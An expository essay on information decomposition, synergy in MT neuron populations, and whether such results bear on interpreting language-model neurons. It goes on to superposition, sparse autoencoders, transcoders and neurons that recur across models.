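For the cells with opposite preferences, the formula gives 0.53 bits of redundancy, because each cell reduces the surprise of each direction by the same amount. The unique parts are zero, and the synergistic part is 0.74 − 0.53 = 0.21 bits, which equals the single-unit loss. These cells therefore have some synergy on this definition, although they have no net synergy.

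In an example from Williams and Beer, all four parts are positive. Of three equally likely outcomes, unit 1 is on only for the first, unit 2 is on only for the second, and both are off for the third. Each unit has a third of a bit of unique information, because it can confirm or exclude an outcome that the other can't. They share 0.58 bits. The synergistic part is a third of a bit, because the third outcome can be confirmed only by seeing that both units are off. The net synergy is about −0.25 bits.

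The definition of redundancy is disputed. Suppose the variable consists of two independent fair bits, and each unit copies one of them. Intuitively, the units share no information and each has 1 unique bit. The formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, because it compares only how much information the units supply about each outcome, not whether that information is the same. Critics therefore added the identity axiom, which requires the redundancy to equal the mutual information between the units when the variable is a copy of both. In this example, the mutual information is zero.

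*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three units, no measure can satisfy that requirement together with Williams and Beer's axioms and the condition that no part is negative. Suppose the three units are two fair bits and their exclusive-or, and the variable is a copy of all three. Any two units determine the third, so there are 2 bits of information in total. By the identity axiom, no two units share any information. But each unit is fully redundant with the other two taken together, which produces three separate parts of 1 bit each. All three parts have to fit within the redundancy among the three possible pairs of units, which can't exceed 2 bits, so the part left over is at most 2 − 3 = −1 bit.

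Researchers have responded by giving up different requirements. *From Babel to Boole* (2023), which studies how the resulting decompositions relate, cites more than a dozen papers that propose alternative ways to define or estimate them, based on ideas as different as common randomness and secret keys. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend the approach for research on AI, including language models. They accept that no definition is best for every purpose, but add that many agree in practical cases.

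A full decomposition is also hard to compute for large groups. Three units already give 18 parts, and Riedl and Rosas call the decomposition intractable for six or more. Researchers therefore tend to decompose pairs and aggregate the results. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* does this for all pairs of recorded neurons in mice moving through a maze. Analysing pairs can't detect information that appears only when three or more neurons are combined. The amount of synergy a study reports thus depends on how it defines synergy and on the size of the groups it analyses, but the net synergy of a given pair is the same under every definition.

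### What independent cells cannot do

In most of the MT analysis, the cells were independent once the stimulus was fixed. This assumption rules out positive net synergy for groups of any size. Write R for the whole word. Its information is

I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S)

For independent responses, the uncertainty that remains once S is known is the sum of the separate uncertainties, so H(R | S) = Σ H(Rᵢ | S). The total uncertainty H(R) can't exceed Σ H(Rᵢ), because any dependence between the cells makes the word more predictable. Therefore

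I(S; R) ≤ Σ H(Rᵢ) − Σ H(Rᵢ | S) = Σ I(S; Rᵢ)

On average, the word carries no more information than the cells' separate contributions added together. Schneidman and colleagues point out that this limit does not apply to single patterns.

In the artificial MT populations, therefore, words carried roughly twice as much information as counts even though net synergy was zero or negative. The one-spike words were synergistic, so other words must have been redundant enough to offset them. The proof does not cover real MT populations, where shared fluctuations could make the net synergy positive.

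It also applies only to the variable that makes the cells independent. Kühn and Gollisch (2019, *Activity Correlations between Direction-Selective Retinal Ganglion Cells Synergistically Enhance Motion Decoding*) recorded direction-selective cells in the salamander retina while a texture moved along a random path. The cells also responded to changes in brightness as light and dark patches passed over them, so a spike could reflect either motion or brightness. They reconstructed the path with a linear decoder, which replaces each spike with a fixed curve and adds up the curves. Pairs of cells with different preferred directions often gave more information together than the sum of what each gave alone, in some cases at least 1.5 times as much. Shuffling the trials to remove shared noise did not significantly change this synergy.

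This doesn't contradict the proof. The cells might be independent when motion and brightness are both fixed, but not when only motion is fixed, because brightness still drives both cells. For example, suppose motion m and brightness b are independent fair bits, the first cell's response is m + b, and the second's is b. The first response determines m only when it is 0 or 2, which happens half the time, so it carries 0.5 bits about m. The second carries none. Subtracting the second response from the first recovers m exactly, so the net synergy is 0.5 bits.

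The subtraction is a weighted sum, which a linear probe can compute, so finding synergy in a network does not imply that linear probes miss the information. The values from Kühn and Gollisch include only the information that linear decoders extract. A better decoder for single cells might find more information in each cell and reduce the measured synergy.

### When a weighted sum loses nothing

Independence has a second consequence, which concerns how to read the word. Let pᵢ(s) be the probability that cell i fires in response to stimulus s, and let nᵢ be 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. Because the cells are independent, the probability of a word is a product with one factor per cell:

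P(word | s) = Π pᵢ(s)^nᵢ (1 − pᵢ(s))^(1 − nᵢ)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each nᵢ appears in it multiplied by a fixed number:

ln P(word | s) = Σ nᵢ ln[pᵢ(s) / (1 − pᵢ(s))] + Σ ln(1 − pᵢ(s))

Call the number that multiplies nᵢ the weight wᵢ(s). The second sum does not depend on the word, so it can be combined with ln P(s) into a constant b(s). Bayes' rule then gives

P(s | word) = exp(b(s) + Σ wᵢ(s) nᵢ) / Σ exp(b(s′) + Σ wᵢ(s′) nᵢ)

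where the outer sum in the denominator runs over all stimuli s′. This is a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the cells' responses, with one set of weights for each stimulus. A linear probe with a softmax at the end has exactly this form, so with the right weights it recovers every probability and loses nothing. (If a cell fires with probability exactly 0 or 1, the weights become infinite, but large finite weights come as close as one likes.)

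For the cells with opposite preferences, the two scores differ by 4.39 × (n₁ − n₂), which favors left when positive and right when negative. The word 10 (n₁ = 1, n₂ = 0) gives odds of 81 to 1 for leftward motion. The pooled count weights both cells equally, so it adds their responses when it should subtract one from the other.

The proof also covers the correlated MT populations in *Combinatorial coding in neural populations*. The paper's model adds a term (J / 2) Σ nᵢnⱼ to the exponent. A weighted sum can't contain these products of responses, but J is the same for every stimulus, so the term multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor and cancels. This leaves a softmax of weighted sums with different weights. In this kind of model, correlations require a nonlinear readout only if they change with the stimulus. Exclusive-or is the extreme case, since the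 two bits always match when y is 0 and always differ when y is 1.

In the MT study, the stimulus s was a direction together with a time since the motion began. An animal that needs to know the direction may not know when the motion started. It then has to add up the probabilities for all possible times t:

P(direction | word) = Σ P(direction, t | word)

Each term has a weighted sum in its exponent, but the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is generally not a weighted sum. Suppose that rightward motion produces the word 11 early and 00 late, while leftward motion produces 10 early and 01 late. The cells are perfectly reliable, so they are independent given the direction and the time. Four weighted sums, one for each combination of direction and time, can identify which combination occurred. But the direction alone is the exclusive-or of the two responses, so a linear threshold can classify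 at most three of the four words correctly. The net synergy is also 1 bit about direction alone, but zero about direction and time together.

Real MT cells needn't behave like this, but the published figures leave open how much a linear readout of direction alone would miss.

### Changing the units

The amount of synergy also depends on what counts as a unit. Let R be a vector of responses and M an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. Calculating MR from R can't create information about S, and calculating R back from MR can't create any either. So

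I(S; MR) = I(S; R)

Changing the coordinate system can change how much information each coordinate carries, even though the joint information stays the same. Suppose we replace the bits x₁ and x₂ of the exclusive-or example with new units u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, which is a rotation and a change of scale. The variable y is 1 exactly when u is 1, and also exactly when v is not 0. Each new unit therefore carries the full bit alone, and since the joint information is still 1 bit, the net synergy goes from +1 to −1. For the cells that prefer opposite directions, the same change puts all 0.74 bits in the difference n₁ − n₂ and none in the sum, which removes both the single-unit loss and the redundancy.

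Such a change does not affect an unrestricted linear probe, because the probe can adjust its weights to compensate. For example, a linear threshold on u and v still gets only three of the four exclusive-or cases right. The change does affect a probe limited to one or a few units, because a variable represented by one coordinate in one system may require many coordinates in another.

Measurements of synergy and single-unit loss therefore depend on the choice of coordinates as well as on the information in the network. The coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so a large single-unit loss there may reflect little more than that choice. This makes MLP neurons a better test.

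## Whether the MT result carries over to language models

The MT study is evidence about single-unit interpretability only if four premises hold:

1. In MT, the pattern of which cells fire carries more information than the total number of spikes.
2. This gap exists because cells with similar tuning differ in other ways.
3. Language-model neurons that respond to similar things also differ from one another.
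4. Describing neurons one at a time discards the same information as a pooled count.

The MT result does not establish that single-neuron explanations of language models miss information held in combinations of neurons. The recordings support the claims about MT, and language-model neurons are plausibly diverse, but a list of separately described neurons keeps track of which neuron is which, unlike a pooled count. Such explanations may still miss this information, but the evidence for that has to come from language models.

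### Diversity in MT and in language models

In MT, patterns carried no more information than counts when the researchers gave every model cell the same tuning and time course. *Combinatorial coding in neural populations* argues that the extra information doesn't require unusual spiking, so it could exist in almost any population of cortical cells. The same reasoning applies to artificial networks, since an unweighted sum can lose information whenever its units aren't interchangeable.

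Neurons in language models often aren't specialized. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) measured how much each neuron in one layer contributes to patterns for archetypes, topics and languages. Few neurons specialized in one of these, and most contributed to many patterns of all three kinds.

Neurons with similar descriptions can differ in function. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives the example of zebra stripes and boarfish stripes. The two concepts are similar, but a model that has to tell the animals apart may use them very differently.

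This diversity is unlike that in MT, where differences in time course could produce the whole gap. A language-model neuron has one activation per token, so it has no time course within a token. Neurons can differ in how often and how strongly they activate, which resembles the differences in responsiveness among MT cells. But the factor of two found in MT can't be used to estimate the size of a gap in a language model.

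### Neuron descriptions and pooled counts

Arora and colleagues examined the neurons in a circuit that makes the verb agree with "secretaries" in sentences beginning "The secretaries near the cars". They list each neuron's layer, number, activation sign and description. One neuron in layer 29 activates before forms of "be" in any language, and another in layer 23 responds to "each", "one" and similar terms. A pooled count would replace this list with a single number, such as the number of active neurons.

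Single-unit descriptions lose information in two other ways that the MT comparison of patterns with counts does not measure. Liu and colleagues point out that most methods give each neuron one fixed description, which hides its other meanings. A list of separate descriptions also leaves out how the neurons vary together.

The closer counterparts of a pooled count are the average of many activations and the norm, or length, of an activation vector:

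‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3) have the same average and the same norm, 5, but different sets of neurons are active in each.

Some interpretability research does use such measures. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy between attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block. They had several models generate 100-token responses and recorded only the norm of each head's output at each token. Two outputs with the same norm can point in different directions, so the synergy values describe how strongly the heads respond but not what they add to the residual stream. The worry about pooling applies much more directly to this method than to a list of neuron descriptions.

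### Noise, recording and ambiguity

Pooling is a serious hypothesis about the brain because averaging can remove noise. In an 8 ms window, an MT cell either fires or stays silent, and it may do the opposite when the same motion appears again. The brain may therefore need many cells to identify a stimulus. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) found that, in one population outside the visual cortex, halving the uncertainty about the stimulus took 174 cells on average.

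An MLP activation, by contrast, is graded, and apart from small rounding differences it is the same every time the model processes the same text, so there is no comparable noise for averaging over neurons to remove. The neurons in an MLP block also aren't interchangeable, since each has its own output vector.

Recording is also easier in a language model. The MT researchers recorded one cell at a time and had to model the correlations between cells. In a language model, a researcher can record every MLP neuron on the same token, for as many texts as needed, and measure how the neurons vary together. This avoids having to assume how they are correlated. Such assumptions can fail in real brains. In one of the populations in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, a model that treated cells as independent given the stimulus captured only some of the correlations.

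Neurons in MT and in language models are also ambiguous for different reasons. A spike in MT is ambiguous largely because firing is random and the window is short, so showing the same motion again provides more evidence. A language model's neurons are ambiguous because unrelated features can activate the same neuron, and running the model again on the same text provides no further evidence. Suppose one neuron responds to French text and to chemistry, and another to French text and to baseball. If both are active, the text is probably French, although neither neuron alone would be enough to tell.

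Combinations could therefore matter more in language models than in MT, for a reason the MT study didn't examine. However, *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes features as overlapping patterns in both brains and artificial networks, so overlap may also contribute to the ambiguity in MT.

### Why mutual information misleads in a deterministic network

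Repeating the MT comparison in the obvious way would reveal little about a language model, even with unlimited data. That would mean calculating the mutual information between the text and the activations, once for the pattern and once for the sum.

Suppose a neuron's activation is slightly different for each of a million passages. Someone with a table matching each value to its passage could identify the passage from that one number, and with it the language, topic and every other property. The neuron would carry as much information about the passages as the whole layer. The sum of the layer's activations would too, if it also differed for every passage. Patterns would then have no advantage over sums or single neurons, regardless of how the network represented information.

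*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that in networks with a strictly increasing nonlinearity, different inputs produce different activations for almost any choice of weights, even in a layer with few neurons. So if the inputs come from a fixed list, the layer's information about the input equals the entropy of the list.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for the vector that a transformer computes at the last token of a prompt. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random choice has no chance of hitting. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which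 the distance isn't zero. They also prove that ordinary gradient descent almost surely keeps the weights out of the set where the distance is zero. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

The proof applies to whole vectors rather than single neurons, and requires a smooth nonlinearity. Inputs that give a ReLU neuron an activation of zero can't be told apart from that neuron's activation alone. Rounding also limits how many inputs can be told apart from one neuron's activation, because a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values. The mutual information would then depend partly on the number format, which has little to do with what the network represents.

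Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by sorting activations into bins. But Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, show that the result depends on the number of bins. With m bins per neuron, d neurons can carry at most d log₂ m bits. Goldfeld and colleagues found that in a small network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, the estimate approached the full 12 bits at every stage of training as the bins got smaller.

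Another approach is to add random noise to each neuron. The mutual information then measures how far apart the activations for different inputs are relative to the noise. This is a meaningful quantity, but it depends partly on the noise level the researcher chooses.

### Usable information

A better approach is to limit the decoder. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use the example of encrypted messages that contain all the information about an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Decrypting the messages makes the information usable without changing the mutual information.

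To define usable information, choose a set V of allowed probes, such as all linear probes with a softmax at the end. Each probe f looks at the activations X and assigns a probability f[X](Y) to the true value of the variable Y. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best allowed probe:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

The usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

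I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of the best allowed probe when it isn't given X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

A linear probe with a softmax can extract 0 bits of usable information about the exclusive-or of two fair bits, because no setting of the probe gives a lower average surprise than always predicting 50 percent. A probe that can also multiply the two bits can extract the full 1 bit.

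Usable information is also easier to estimate. For a suitably limited set of probes, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves the bound.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against limiting the probe. They think probing should estimate mutual information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. They also show that if the language model BERT never produces the same vector twice, its vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, take this as a reason to measure something other than mutual information. Giving every sentence a different whole number would preserve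 the same information, but nobody could easily find the nouns from the number.

For comparing neurons with groups, Hewitt and colleagues have the better argument, because unlimited decoding can make a single neuron look as good as the whole layer. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. But no single set of probes suits every purpose, so a good test should use more than one set.

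### A direct test

The closest equivalent of the MT experiment would use a group of neurons from one layer whose top-activating texts are similar. In gated models, where activations can be strongly negative, the researcher would first flip the signs of activations where necessary so that the shared description always corresponds to positive values. This is like lining up the preferred directions of the MT cells.

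The researcher would then choose a variable related to the shared description. For neurons that respond to plural nouns, it could be whether the noun is the subject of the sentence. Each probe would be trained on one set of documents and tested on another, and the best single neuron would have to be chosen without looking at the test documents. The main comparisons would be:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
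|---|---|
| Linear probe on all neurons vs. linear probe on their sum | Pooling loss |
| Linear probe on all neurons vs. linear probe on the best neuron | Single-unit loss |
| Nonlinear vs. linear probe, both on all neurons | Linear-readout loss |
| Nonlinear probe trained on real data vs. on shuffled data | Loss from ignoring how neurons vary together |

The comparisons with the sum and the best neuron should be repeated with nonlinear probes on both sides. Otherwise, a sum that determines the variable nonlinearly, as in exclusive-or, would look uninformative.

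Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, can measure what the rest of the group adds to the best neuron. The researcher gives one probe the whole group and a second probe the best neuron with zeros in place of the others, then subtracts the second score from the first. Scoring the others separately and subtracting the best neuron's score would understate their contribution if they lack something that the best neuron supplies. Hewitt and colleagues found such a difference when they compared one layer of the language model ELMo with its input layer. Subtracting the layers' separate scores gave the later layer an advantage of 0.16 bits about parts of speech, whereas conditional probing found that it added 0.20 bits.

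Chaplin and colleagues used the same kind of shuffling on their MT recordings. *The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations* (2021) notes that this shuffling preserves each cell's statistics. In a language model, the researcher would shuffle each neuron's activations among examples with the same value of the variable, for example among all nouns that are subjects.

A probe trained on this data can learn how each neuron responds to subjects and non-subjects, but not how the neurons vary together. Given enough data, a flexible enough probe does as well as someone who has a perfect description of each neuron separately and assumes that the neurons are independent. Testing the probe on real, unshuffled data therefore addresses the worry about single-unit interpretability more directly than the MT comparison does. Real descriptions are much less exact, so they would lose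 more information.

The result needs careful interpretation because shuffling has a different effect in language models. In neuroscience, shuffling among repeated showings of one stimulus removes correlations due to shared noise. A language model gives the same activations each time a text is repeated, so the researcher has to shuffle among different texts. This removes correlations due to the texts' other properties, such as topic or language.

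A probe trained on shuffled data can also be overconfident. If two neurons are exact copies, it treats them as independent and counts the same evidence twice. Its top prediction may still be correct, but its probabilities will be too extreme, which lowers the measured usable information. The researcher should therefore also report accuracy.

Studies of brain cells give no reason to expect a particular result in language models. The title of *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) indicates that correlations can help, while *Interpretation of Correlated Neural Variability from Models of Feed-Forward and Recurrent Circuits* (2017) describes a case where they do slight harm.

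### Partial versions of the test

No one appears to have published this whole test on MLP neurons with similar top-activating texts. The closest partial version uses the residual stream. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained separate probes on the whole activation vector, the vector scaled to length 1, and the norm alone. Probes on the scaled vector did about as well as those on the original, while probes on the norm were close to chance.

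For these variables, almost all the linearly usable information was in the pattern, a more extreme result than in MT. This result doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream, because rotating a vector leaves its norm unchanged. But the norm combines thousands of coordinates with no common preference, whereas the MT study pooled cells that all preferred the same direction. The experiment also didn't probe the best single coordinate, so it can't measure how much information is lost by reading only one unit.

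The norm still affects what a model does. When Aparin and Gaintseva pushed activations strongly toward a concept, letting the norm grow modestly made the model up to 1.8 times better at predicting ordinary text, measured by perplexity. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that changing the direction impaired different abilities than changing the norm, even when both moved the vector equally far.

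Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, come closer to comparing how many neurons are active with which ones are active. They generated 64 answers to each question and recorded which MLP neurons contributed strongly to each answer. Correct answers tended to activate fewer neurons, so one method chose the answer with the fewest. Another chose the answer whose set of active neurons overlapped most with those of its closest matches among the other answers. *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs* (2026) also linked errors to higher counts, finding more active neurons on questions that models got wrong.

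On a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason, the overlap method averaged 79.9 percent correct across mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. The count averaged 77.3 percent, barely better than the 76.7 percent expected from picking an answer at random. The two methods tied on mathematics. On a second model, the overlap method did worse than random picking on two programming benchmarks. The overlap method also works like a vote among the answers, while the count scores each answer separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using identity instead of count.

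## Why one neuron responds to many things and one feature spreads over many neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages from a browser to a web server) and Korean text. You can't tell from its activation alone which of the four is present. Researchers often conflate three terms for situations like this. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. A distributed feature is represented by a pattern over many neurons. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions have to overlap.

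If a layer represents more features than it has neurons (superposition), some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons and distributed features can both occur without superposition, so finding them doesn't prove that a network uses it.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the simplest example. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one on each neuron, so that their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives

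(0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71)

Each neuron now responds to both features, and each feature spreads over both neurons. But the features' directions are still at right angles, so 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂ gives the exact value of the first feature, whatever the value of the second. With two features in two dimensions, there is no superposition.

The nonlinearity in an MLP block gives features a reason to line up with neurons. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that this incentive can be weak, because rare features seldom occur together and a network then loses little by mixing them. In other cases, the calculation itself calls for mixtures. A network can multiply two numbers by using

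xy = (x + y)² / 4 − (x − y)² / 4

because a few ReLU neurons can approximate the square of a single sum. Some neurons then respond to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would think all of them polysemantic, although the network represents only two quantities.

Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose that four equally likely features each call for a different next token, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average surprise is ¾ × log₂ 3 = 1.19 bits. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, so its average surprise is 1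 bit. Training a model to predict text minimizes average surprise, so it favors the polysemantic neuron.

### Three features in two coordinates

The smallest cases of superposition are easy to work out by hand. Shi and colleagues place three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

| Active feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
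| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

A reading of −0.5 on the first coordinate could mean either feature 2 or feature 3, and the second coordinate tells them apart. A reading of 0 on the second coordinate could mean either feature 1 or no feature, and the first coordinate shows which. If the four cases are equally likely, each coordinate carries 1.5 bits and both together carry 2, so reading only one coordinate loses half a bit.

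Even with superposition, separate descriptions of the two coordinates can identify the feature if they are exact. But superposition makes the exact amounts matter, and short verbal descriptions usually leave them out.

To read a feature from the two coordinates, multiply them by that feature's direction and add up the results. When only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the readings for the three features are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The two wrong readings are interference, and their size is the overlap between the directions:

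(1, 0) · (−0.5, 0.87) = −0.5

A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, leaving the correct values 0, 1, 0. This works for any positive value of the feature as long as the others are inactive.

If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the coordinates are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear but at half their true strength. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the coordinates are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

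Such errors matter little when features are rarely active. If each feature is independently active on 1 percent of tokens, about 1 percent of the tokens with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of all tokens, that share is 57 percent.

No arrangement of three features in two dimensions avoids interference. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least d(d − m) / m. Here that minimum is 1.5, which the triangle reaches with six ordered pairs at 0.25 each. Individual overlaps can be much smaller in a large layer. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically overlap by less than 0.01.

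How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues put two features, each either 0 or 1, on a single coordinate by subtracting one from the other, h = f₁ − f₂. Estimating f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) is wrong only when both features are active. If each is active 1 percent of the time, these estimates explain 99 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear estimate explains only 50 percent, however rare the features are. A low linear regression score therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing. A linear classifier does much better here, because h is above 0.5 exactly when f₁ is active and f₂ isn't.

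### The toy models behind the idea

Earlier interpretability papers had speculated about superposition, and mathematicians had long studied how to recover a list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small neural networks learn such arrangements by themselves. Its features are artificial numbers, each of which is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to reconstruct them:

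h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were zero. When they were almost never zero, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and left out the rest. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

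The loss function explains the difference. Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. Representing another feature lowers the first sum, but once the dimensions have run out, the overlap raises the second by at least as much. With the ReLU, and with only feature i active at value 1, the interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps then cost nothing, and a negative constant bⱼ can cancel small positive ones too. In a pentagon of directions with length 1, neighbors overlap by 0.31. Setting bⱼ to −0.31 removes that interference, but also lowers an active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69.

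These experiments are weaker evidence about MLP neurons than about how networks store features. The vector h has no nonlinearity of its own, so its coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. The paper also presents networks that compute absolute values in superposition, but says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a toy model, researchers know the features because they made them. In a real model, they have to estimate both the features and their directions. The sparse autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained does this with a second, much simpler network. It takes the vector x of a layer's activations on one token and computes a new set of numbers, often called latents:

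fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ, each of length 1:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k

Training adjusts the weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so that only a few latents are active on each token. The penalty is essential because there are usually more directions than neurons, and many combinations of directions could produce the same vector.

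Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned the three directions in the triangle and uses them both as eᵢ and as dᵢ, with all the constants at zero. The activations (−0.5, 0.87) give the latents 0, 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. The autoencoder has turned two ambiguous coordinates into one active latent that stands for feature 2. Researchers can then collect the texts that activate this latent and describe it in words, as they do for neurons.

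Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. They avoided more powerful algorithms partly because these might recover features that the model can't access. The autoencoder and an MLP layer both read their input with weighted sums and a simple nonlinearity, so they should have similar abilities.

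### How a transcoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations but doesn't explain how the MLP block computed them. A transcoder imitates the block's whole calculation. Its latents read the vector x that enters the block, and their directions add up to an estimate of what the block adds to the residual stream:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

MLP output ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k

This has the same form as the original MLP block, but it usually has many more units, and training keeps few of them active at a time. A researcher can use these weights to follow a calculation from one latent to the next without interpreting the polysemantic neurons in between.

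### What can go wrong with learned dictionaries

Neither method reconstructs a real model perfectly. In the triangle, when features 1 and 2 are both active, the autoencoder's latents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. They rebuild (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), leaving half of the vector as an error term. An explanation built from latents must either include such terms as unexplained parts or leave them out and describe a slightly different model. When transcoders replace several layers, the errors in one layer also affect the next.

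Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and their choice affects what each latent represents. A larger dictionary may split one latent into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For instance, a latent for French text might be replaced by separate latents for French recipes and French news. Shi and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can score well even if it has split one of the network's features in this way. The number of latents is therefore a poor guide to the number of features.

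Dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting points can also contain different latents. Shi and colleagues distinguish between reading a feature's value from the activations and identifying the direction along which the network represents it. These are easy to confuse, but a method can do the first without doing the second.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, probes and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this with a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. Shi and colleagues similarly report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

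A clear description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Better evidence comes from changing the latent and checking the effect on the model's output, and from repeating the analysis on an untrained network.

### Neurons that recur across models

Neurons are already part of the network, so they don't depend on a second round of training. But they do differ between models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons appear in more than one model. They ran about 10 million tokens of text through pairs of separately trained language models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons matched if each was the neuron most correlated with the other. The models came from four families and had up to about 30 billion parameters.

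The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons N:

matched neurons = c × N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

When the number of neurons grew tenfold, the number of matches grew three- to fivefold, so the matched share fell by half or more. Untrained networks produced very few matches and showed no such trend, so the trend can't be explained by larger models simply offering more chances for a match.

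Dravid and colleagues also compared each neuron's output vector with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. In larger models, matched neurons favored smaller sets of tokens more strongly, while unmatched neurons showed almost no such preference. Matched neurons also shifted toward specialized text such as computer code and mathematics. One matched neuron picked out JavaScript from code in several languages almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also activated on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06.

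Dravid and colleagues explain these trends as competition between features for limited capacity. In their mathematical model, the importance of the feature with rank r is proportional to r^(−β), and the capacity for keeping features separate is proportional to N. The best allocation gives the most important features clean neurons and leaves the rest mixed. The number of clean neurons then grows as N^(1/β), so the measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. But the model assumes superposition, so its good fit doesn't show that superposition causes the trends.

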